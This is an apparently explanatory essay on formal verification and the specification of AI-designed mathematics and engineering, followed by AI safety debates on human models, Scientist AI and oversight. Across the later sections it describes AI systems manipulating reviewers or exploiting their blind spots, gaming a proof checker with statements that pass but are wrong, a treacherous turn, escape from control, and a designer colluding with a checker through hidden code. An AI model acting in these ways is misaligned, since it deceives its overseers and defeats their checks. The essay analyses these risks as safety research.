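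Several mathematicians found the manuscripts hard to read, although opinions varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The blog post *Slopocalypse* called the whole collection disorganised.

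These are a few people's reactions to different papers, and nobody appears to have measured readability across the collection. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, not polished articles. For OpenAI's earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised every argument.

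Poor writing does much more harm when there is no formal proof. If a badly written paper comes with a Lean proof of the right statement, people can use the theorem while they wait for a better explanation. Without a Lean proof, they have to understand the paper before they can accept the result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant to him, only one of which had a formal proof.

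Mathematicians also want to know why theorems are true. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists initiated a declaration, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, that describes solving problems as only a proxy for understanding. A prover that had to provide understanding would need to suit its proofs to its readers. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in his slides *Lean* that formal mathematics is easier to read than an ordinary paper because readers can click on any term to see its definition. They can choose what to look up, so the prover does not have to predict what they know. But Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 13 million lines, so few people will read through it this way.

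### What people still have to read

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes an example from January 2026. An AI coding assistant translated an inequality needed for a project on prime numbers into Lean. The inequality contained n^(3/2), but the assistant wrote the exponent as a division of natural numbers, which in Lean discards the remainder. The exponent became 1, so for n = 10,000 the term equaled 10,000 instead of 1,000,000.

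AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, quickly proved the wrong inequality. The mistake was then noted in another entry in the project's records, and Tao approved a correction that removed the proof. He blamed himself for not reviewing the translation carefully enough, since Lean had accepted its form and it had looked right. He thought a person formalising the proof by hand might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy, but an AI tool might not.

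Tao considered this a minor delay. Somebody would have found the error when they tried to use the inequality in a later proof, provided that the final theorems were stated correctly. The specification of a bridge is like one of those final theorems because no later proof depends on it, so a similar mistake in it may not be found until the bridge is built.

Lean's default values can also make a proof misleading. To keep its rules simple, Lean's mathematical library assigns values to some expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. For example, it sets the least upper bound of a set of real numbers to 0 if the set has no upper bound. Suppose a specification defines a bracket's peak stress as the least upper bound of the stresses it experiences, and requires that peak to stay below 250 million pascals. If an idealised model of the bracket vibrates more and more violently without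 limit, its peak stress is formally 0, and Lean will accept a proof that the bracket meets the specification.

### Why software cannot do all the translation

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which an equation containing n has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation has a solution for every n, the number doesn't exist, and a faithful translator would have to stop. But Lean defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so it will accept a careless translation. To know whether to stop, the translator must find out whether such an n exists.

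No program can do that for every equation. The proof builds on Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of finding a general method for deciding whether equations like these have whole-number solutions. No such method exists. The translator's task is harder still, and would remain impossible even with a device that solved the halting problem by determining whether any given program will ever stop. Bastounis and colleagues show that, for any given level of difficulty, some other ambiguities are harder.

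This worst-case result does not establish how often real texts contain such definitions. The specification of a pump bracket, for example, is unlikely to contain an unsolvable equation. People have no general method for resolving these definitions either. A translator could avoid this mistake by refusing to use any object until it had proved that the object exists, but it would then reject some sound texts.

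Their more practical objection is that an AI system typically revises its translation until Lean accepts it, which rewards any statement the system can prove, whether or not it is the intended one. Changing "odd" to "prime" in "there are infinitely many odd numbers" gives another true theorem, and Lean cannot detect the switch. Translating the Lean code back into English might help a reader notice it, but someone would then have to check that translation too.

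### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured such errors on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could see Lean's error messages and try again, produced valid Lean code for 198 of them (87.2%). Human reviewers checked the translations that two AI judges had rejected and confirmed that 54, or 27% of the valid translations, differed in meaning from the textbook statements. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge et al., 2026) used an AI judge to examine three projects that had translated large parts of textbooks.

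| System and material | Valid Lean statements that differed from the source |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent, university textbooks | 27% or more |
| GPT-6 Astra, same textbooks | 0.5% or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5, same textbooks | 1.4% or more |
| OpenMath, numerical analysis | 42% |
| M2F, mostly analysis | 25% |
| RepoProver, algebraic combinatorics | 18% |

The first three figures are minimums because they count only errors among the translations that the judges rejected. AI reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5, identified the two newer models' errors. The textbooks may also have been in both models' training data. Even so, the newer models are clearly much better at short, standard statements.

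The three projects show errors that can occur in longer and less familiar material. OpenMath, which Meek and colleagues built themselves with an older model, covered a subject that was mostly missing from Lean's library. One theorem in the textbook applies to square matrices of every size, but the Lean version covers only sizes one to seven. Other translations added assumptions or left out part of a definition. Two of the researchers checked 20 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two, the judge had rejected faithful translations, so the figures for unfaithful translations may be somewhat high. M2F's figure is also less informative, since the judge mostly compared its code with descriptions that M2F had written.

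Zhang and colleagues also tested how much Lean's error messages help. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 valid translations, of which the AI judges accepted 45. With error messages, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the pressure to satisfy the checker also increased, from 9 to 76, the number of valid translations that the judges rejected, even though no person's approval was involved.

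Small error rates add up in a long specification. If each of 50 statements has a 1.4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. If each has a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one error is about 22%. A wrong statement may be harmless, but a reviewer has to find it before she can tell.

### Four decisions for a person

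Eigner and colleagues describe the problem using three terms that also apply outside mathematics. The claim is what the author says, the artefact is the formal theorem, script or simulation that the computer runs, and the verdict is what the tool reports. A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it doesn't show that the artefact matches the claim. Agreement between two AI systems doesn't show this either, because both may have misread the claim in the same way.

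The method reserves four decisions for a person. Before any tools run, she states the claims, what will count as success and how to read any doubtful wording. After they run, she reviews how the AI read each ambiguous claim. An audit then compares every artefact with its claim, and she decides whether to retry, accept the difference, change the claim or stop. Finally, she accepts or rejects the verdicts.

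In a small demonstration, a system checked the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of 0 or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The system tested two readings of 0.37 rather than guessing which one was meant. The proof checker Lean disproved the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37, but only the author can say which reading was intended.

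The audit also includes a simple test that would suit engineering, in which the reviewer changes one assumption or number at a time and runs the check again. If a proof that the pump bracket will hold still passes after the force is raised from 2,000 newtons to 2 million, the proof probably doesn't use the force, and the reviewer has found a fault without reading the proof.

Eigner and colleagues have tried only the first stage of the method, on two short claims, so there is little evidence of how well it works. The same AI wrote the input for every tool, so it could have repeated the same misreading each time. Eigner and colleagues accept that only a person who knows what the author meant will catch such a mistake. With hundreds of results, the method can point that person to the doubtful ones, but it cannot guarantee that the others are right.

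### Tests and simulations

A formal specification can replace much software testing. In the earlier example of a company's program that deletes customer records after 90 days, tests run the program on particular records, whereas a formal proof covers every possible record. But if the specification requires only that no record older than 90 days remain, a program that deletes everything satisfies it. Adding a requirement that newer records survive rules out that program, but not one that deletes an old record that a court has ordered the company to preserve. The company would then be breaking the law even though the proof is valid for all inputs.

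Ordinary tests have the same weakness and also miss cases. Eigner and colleagues note that when researchers made the tests in a standard programming benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the AI-written solutions that had passed proved wrong. A designer trained to pass the original tests would have received full reward for those faulty solutions.

The specification for a physical design also has to describe nature. A simulator divides a bracket into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. A simulator that works properly gives the correct answer for its model, but it cannot show that the model has the right steel, the right load or small enough pieces. If the model leaves out vibration, the simulator will miss problems caused by it, just as a reviewer who forgot about vibration would. A proof assistant could check the simulator's arithmetic, but only measurements can show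 that real steel behaves like the model.

The more a product depends on its users, the more information about people its specification has to include. A theorem about prime numbers requires none. For a pump that delivers drugs to hospital patients, Lean could check that the alarm starts within two seconds of a blockage, but not that a tired nurse will hear it in a noisy ward. Someone could use studies of hearing to turn that requirement into a minimum loudness at a given distance. Preventing a nurse from entering 100 when she means 10 is harder, because the rule has to reflect how people mistype. Like a style guide for code, a specification with such rules contains a small human model, and the designer receives whatever information about people is in it.

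### Who writes the specification

People could write the specification themselves, and the prover would then need no model of people beyond what the text contains. This is practical for a one-line theorem but much less so for a drug pump whose requirements fill hundreds of pages, where developers will be tempted to have an AI write the formal specification.

How much that AI needs to know about people depends on how complete its instructions are. If it only translates requirements that people have already stated precisely, it mostly needs to know conventions, such as that 3/2 in an exponent means one and a half. Eigner and colleagues handle many such cases with published rules, for example that natural numbers include 0 and that a printed decimal may be rounded. Where a rule would be risky, the system can present both readings and let the author choose. It can do this without predicting what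 the author would approve of or overlook.

Filling in missing requirements takes far more knowledge of people than proving that a design meets the stated ones. To ask whether a court might order the company to keep a record, or whether a nurse will hear the alarm, a system must know a good deal about what people want and what they leave unsaid. This amounts to a full human model. Such questions are useful because an engineer who is asked about vibration will probably remember to include it in the specification. The prover can do without a human model only because the writer of the specification, whether a person or another AI, has one.

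Developers could keep the specification writer separate from the designer, as with a frozen solver and its translator. The specification writer would talk to people but design nothing, and the designer would receive the finished specification and the results of Lean's proof checks. Reviewers would read much less, since a specification is usually far shorter than the proof that a design meets it. They should approve the specification before the designer starts, and nobody should relax it just because the designer cannot find a proof.

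The specification writer would need to be trained with the same care. If developers reward it when reviewers approve its specifications, it may learn to write specifications that look complete even if they aren't. If they reward it when the designer succeeds, it may learn to write specifications that are easy to satisfy, much as error messages led GPT-5.2 to write more statements that were valid but wrong.

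Keeping the systems apart prevents the designer from learning which omissions reviewers tend to miss, but it may produce a flawed design without knowing this. Suppose the specification for a footbridge lists every load but doesn't require a handrail, and the designer is scored on using as little steel as possible. It will leave out the handrail to save steel, and Lean will correctly confirm that the bridge meets its specification.

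## What is gained and lost by keeping people out of the designer

A designer that knew more about people might have pointed out that the footbridge in the last example needed a handrail, but it would also have been better able to exploit its reviewers' blind spots. In their 2021 discussion, Garrabrant and Shah compared the risks of giving a system this knowledge with the risks of training it in a way that keeps the knowledge out.

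### Manipulation and alien reasoning

People who give feedback on how a system reasons also teach it about themselves. It could learn enough to manipulate them without their detecting this in time. Developers can reduce that risk by rewarding only results, but the system must then discover how to reason by itself, through a long search that Garrabrant compared to evolution. Such a search doesn't favour methods that people would recognise, and in Shah's summary, the system's process "could be wild". Engineers might get excellent alloys from it for years without knowing what else it was computing, or how it would behave on a problem unlike any in its training.

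Garrabrant called the two risks different in kind and was unsure which was greater. He thought a system confined to science might well be safer, but that it might be obvious that a complete lack of feedback on process was the larger risk. He was not satisfied with any existing plan, so he wanted researchers to study both routes, and he thought they had neglected the one without human models. Shah did not expect that route to work. Considering the whole plan and not only its risks, he guessed that one based on oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

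### A line that overseers could police

Garrabrant's strongest argument is that a ban on thinking about people at all would be easier to enforce than a ban only on manipulating them. He thought that 20 years of serious effort might produce tools that read a network's internal activity well enough to tell very advanced thinking about physics from thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling a system that models people honestly from one that is trying to manipulate them. This argument does not appear in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which he and Kumar had published two years earlier.

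The pump bracket shows why the second distinction is harder. Suppose a tool finds that the designer represents the fact that this engineer checks the welds first. Under a ban on thinking about people, that is already a violation, whatever the fact is used for. If the ban covers only manipulation, the overseers must find out how the designer uses the fact. An honest designer might put the weld calculation on the first page to save the engineer time, while a manipulative one might move the bracket's weak point away from the welds. Both need the same fact to predict what she will look at, and they differ only in how they use the prediction.

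Shah agreed that overseers would find the second distinction harder, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He expected a system under good oversight to learn some information about people without manipulating them. Overseers could look inside the network for concepts connected with deception, train the system on cases designed to provoke bad behaviour, and examine what it would have done in other circumstances. He also suspected that good reasoning is too messy for sharp distinctions and hard to separate from what people want.

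A ban on thinking about people would also be hard to apply to most current models. A designer built on a language model represents people throughout its network, so an alarm triggered by every such representation would sound constantly. The ban suits a designer that starts with almost no representations of people, but even there its boundary is unclear. One listener asked about reasoning about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals. A system that reasoned this way might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found such reasoning frightening too, though less so than reasoning about people, and Shah would probably forbid it. But Garrabrant feared that no system could do anything very powerful without it, in which case developers would have to permit some of what the ban is meant to exclude.

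### Competition and scale

Another listener objected that a system unable to deal with people would be uncompetitive, and Shah largely agreed. Garrabrant could suggest only speculative uses that might compensate, such as designing a brain scanner good enough to let people run a safer AI based on human thought. Shah also thought that developers would have turned to human feedback even if nobody had worried about safety, because giving feedback is much easier than writing down exactly what to reward. A careful developer that avoided human feedback would have to accept slower progress than its rivals or persuade them to avoid it too.

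Shah's objection about scale is more serious because it would apply even if every developer cooperated. He thought that leaving out human models would make a system safer if it was somewhat smarter than people. Such a system could not carry out a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against people, because that requires predicting them. But a far more capable system with goals would probably seek more resources, and to get them it would have to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. It could learn about them very quickly, and the protection would then disappear when people needed it most. If people had overseen the system's reasoning from the beginning, they could at least hope that it was trying to do what they wanted.

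In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from very advanced AI published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that a system much smarter than people could learn from far less evidence than they need. He also thinks such a system could probably escape people's control just by producing outputs for them to look at, especially if it had trained on huge amounts of internet text. On this view, a system's ignorance of people would make escape harder but would not be a reliable safeguard.

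Garrabrant said he would not want to use systems restricted in this way forever, because human values must eventually shape the future. Shah did not object to postponing the problem, and neither thought people needed a system of unlimited intelligence. The restriction is therefore most plausible for a limited period and a limited range of ability. Even within that range, it does not address harm that a system causes without any intent.

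### The fusion generator

The researcher John Wentworth describes harm of this kind in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Someone asks GPT-N, an imaginary future language model, to design a cheap fusion generator that an amateur could build in a garage. The design works as promised, and the user shares it online. But the user never thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. If asked, GPT-N would have answered yes. Nobody can take back the design once it is public, and eventually people work out how to make the bomb.

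An independent audit would not have helped. The reviewers could have correctly confirmed that the generator produced power, leaked no radiation and matched its drawings. They missed the hazard that mattered because they didn't ask about it, not because anyone deceived them.

A designer needs to know more than physics to warn a user, unprompted, that a generator could be turned into a bomb. A system that knew only physics might work out that a small change would release the generator's energy in a millionth of a second, but it might also work out thousands of other facts, such as that the coolant would corrode copper pipes or that the magnets would stop a mechanical watch. To recognise that the user must hear the first fact, it has to know that some people would build a bomb, that most people badly want to prevent this, and that the user has probably not thought of it. Knowing what the user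 has probably not thought of would also help a designer hide a flaw.

Developers could supply some of this knowledge in advance by requiring every design to come with an answer to a fixed question, such as whether anyone could turn it into a weapon. Wentworth makes a similar point about table saws, some of which stop automatically when the blade touches skin and so protect users even when they forget to be careful. But a list of such questions would cover only what the developers thought of.

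A forum exchange titled *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* shows how much such a list could miss. One participant noted that a goal for a fusion reactor might limit radiation but omit toxic chemicals, waste heat, or magnets strong enough to disrupt nearby electronics. Someone replied that people could set smaller tasks, such as building the auxiliary power system from a given set of parts, and check each one. These checks should help them find a leak or a faulty cable, but would be much less likely to reveal the bomb, which depends on what someone does with the finished generator.

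Wentworth argues that when safety depends on the user asking the right question, every use brings another chance of disaster. Suppose users overlook a disastrous hazard in 1% of powerful designs. Over 200 designs, the chance that they overlook at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A commenter replied that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people have learned to use dangerous technology more carefully. If the 1% rate fell by a fiftieth with each new design, the chance of ever overlooking such a hazard would stay below about 39%, however many designs followed. But this kind of learning depends on people surviving their accidents, and the first hazard they overlook might be a bomb that anyone can build.

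One commenter considered the scenario a problem of misuse, to be solved by controlling who can use such models. That would keep the model away from people who wanted a bomb, but a few well-meaning users could still publish the generator without asking about the danger. Another commenter suggested that a system should help only when it judges that the user understands the consequences, and otherwise keep talking until they do. This might well have prevented the disaster, but a system that can judge what a user understands, and change it through conversation, has exactly the abilities that Garrabrant wanted to keep out.

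Knowledge of people would not guarantee a warning either. A further comment described a model that only predicts what people would write. If 99% of those who invented such a generator saw the danger and kept quiet, the only published instructions would come from the careless 1%. A model that accurately predicted published instructions would then leave out the warning, as they did.

Wentworth concluded that the more complicated the problems an AI can solve, the more it needs its own model of what people want. He later agreed that a human inventor could make the same mistake, and said that a system's ability to notice subtle problems must grow along with its ability to design things. His argument conflicts with Garrabrant's if a single system has to both design things and notice their problems. Developers might instead give the knowledge of people to a separate system that looks for hazards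 in finished designs but has no power to change them.

### Help with aligning other systems

Aligning AI, like warning of hazards, requires knowledge of people. Some developers hope that their first very advanced AI will help them align the next one. Hubinger pointed out that STEM AI could not do this, because its safety depends on its never thinking about people, including how to align AI with them. None of the other ten proposals he compared had this limitation. STEM AI would still advance technology in general, which could make it much easier for anyone to build powerful AI without making that AI any more likely to be aligned.

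He saw two ways to reduce the problem. The technology could give its developers a large enough lead to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. They could also direct the system towards inventions that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). He was unsure whether that was feasible or would help much.

The limitation may be less complete than Hubinger suggests. A mathematical system could prove that a training method always reaches a certain kind of solution, since such a proof need not mention people. Somebody else would have to decide that the property was worth proving. Much of the remaining theory concerns agents in general, a subject Shah would probably exclude.

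### Plans too advanced to inspect

People who check a design also have to foresee what will happen when it is used. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that they could not do this for a system far more capable than themselves. The system would consider options they never think of, and its output would take effect in a world they only partly understand. If it could achieve something they could not, its plan would have to rely on facts they did not know. Therefore, if reviewers could foresee every effect of a plan, the system that produced it would be much weaker than people in the plan's field.

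Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct drawing of one and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered. He adds that a system that understood its own situation could choose outputs that mislead people about how capable it is. Leaving out models of people would help against that kind of deception, but it wouldn't make the drawing any easier to understand, since a design can be impossible to follow even when it isn't meant to mislead.

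Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calls this claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks that in almost every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He also rejects Yudkowsky's assumption that safety depends on a single decisive plan. He thinks the first AI systems to transform the world will probably learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these skills in large projects that at first involve many people. He expects AI to become very useful, including for alignment research, before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

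The air conditioner example partly supports Christiano, since anyone can feel the cold air without knowing any physics. But showing that a machine does no harm is harder than showing that it works, because the search for harmful effects has no obvious end. CFC refrigerants came into use around 1930, and engineers understood very well how they cooled a room, yet chemists did not show until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Christiano's general rule is therefore most convincing where people can state everything they need from a design and measure it.

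Yudkowsky also says that people could not foresee everything an equally clever person might do to fool them. Keeping information about people out of the designer could still help, because an honest engineer's drawings are easier to check than a swindler's, and a designer that knows nothing about its reviewers is more like the honest engineer.

A second AI could do the checking, but Yudkowsky doubts that this would work between very advanced systems. An AI that designs tiny machines might hide in its design the code for a new AI that would share control of the world between the designer and the checker. The checker could find the code and approve the design because of it, while people saw nothing wrong. Such collusion requires a checker with goals of its own, which a simple proof checker such as Lean lacks. But a system able to notice that a generator could become a bomb would have to be far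 more capable than Lean, so its developers would need some other reason to trust it.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes Scientist AI, a system with broad knowledge but no goals. Its world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. When several theories fit, the system would average their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. The design is meant to remove an assumption in Shah's argument about scale, that the system seeks resources, while still allowing the system to know about people.

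Reviewers would read the theories as chains of cause and effect, in mathematics or ordinary language, and could ask for more detail about any step. A preference for short theories would be the main pressure towards readable ones, although a short theory can still be hard to read. Each additional bit in a theory's statement halves its starting probability, so hiding ten bits of instructions in a theory would make it 1,024 times less likely at the outset. The system would also favour explanations whose statements fit together and reduce its uncertainty. Neither this standard nor the preference for short theories is based on what reviewers like.

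Bengio and his co-authors do not expect people to follow everything. A physicist may know the equations for flowing water and still judge by intuition where a splash will land. The inference machine would make similar quick estimates, many of them hard to interpret in full. The explanations would show which causes the system considered, but not always how it reached a particular number.

In scientific work, the system would screen out dangerous experiments and propose ones likely to distinguish between competing theories. People would carry out or simulate these experiments, and the results would feed into the next round. Reviewers could therefore compare the system's predictions with measurements instead of relying on how persuasive a theory sounded.

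*The Case for Scientist AI*, a later account of the design by its developer, LawZero, proposes sorting the training data into facts, such as measurements and proved theorems, and records of what people have said. "The bridge is safe" would enter the data as something a particular engineer said, and the system would have to judge separately whether it was true. This addresses the problem of a reporter that predicts people's beliefs instead of reporting what is true. But the system would still need a model of people to understand why they say false things.

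LawZero also requires that the training signal never depend on the effects of the system's answers. A reviewer's approval is one such effect, so the central predictor could not learn from it. A separate component, the Explainer, would put the reasons for the predictor's probabilities into words. If developers trained the Explainer on readers' approval, it could still learn to please them. LawZero describes another division of labour, in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator judges them, so that the component that produces a persuasive proposal would not also judge its merits.

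Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate how much doing so would add to the risk of certain harms. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a set of steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause one of the listed harms. The system therefore withholds its answer.

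A similar check might have caught the danger of the fusion generator, even though the user never asked about bombs. The developers would have to list the outcomes they wanted to avoid, such as mass deaths, but not every design feature that might lead to them. The system would need to predict that someone would modify the generator and use it as a weapon, which takes a good deal of knowledge about people. To give the warning that Wentworth wanted, Scientist AI would therefore have to keep the kind of knowledge that Garrabrant wanted to exclude.

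Bengio and his co-authors also describe how a general Scientist AI could generate training data about one field, which developers could use to train a specialist with no expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking. This would avoid much of the difficulty of filtering human text, provided that the general system's knowledge of people did not carry over into the specialist. But they warn that narrow systems with goals might collude if their skills complemented one another. A designer that could not persuade anyone might work with a translator that could, which would undo much of the benefit of separating their skills. Bengio and his co-authors therefore consider systems without goals the safest kind.

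The researchers who proposed Scientist AI acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Its probabilities would be exactly right only with unlimited computing power. When they wrote, researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI models.
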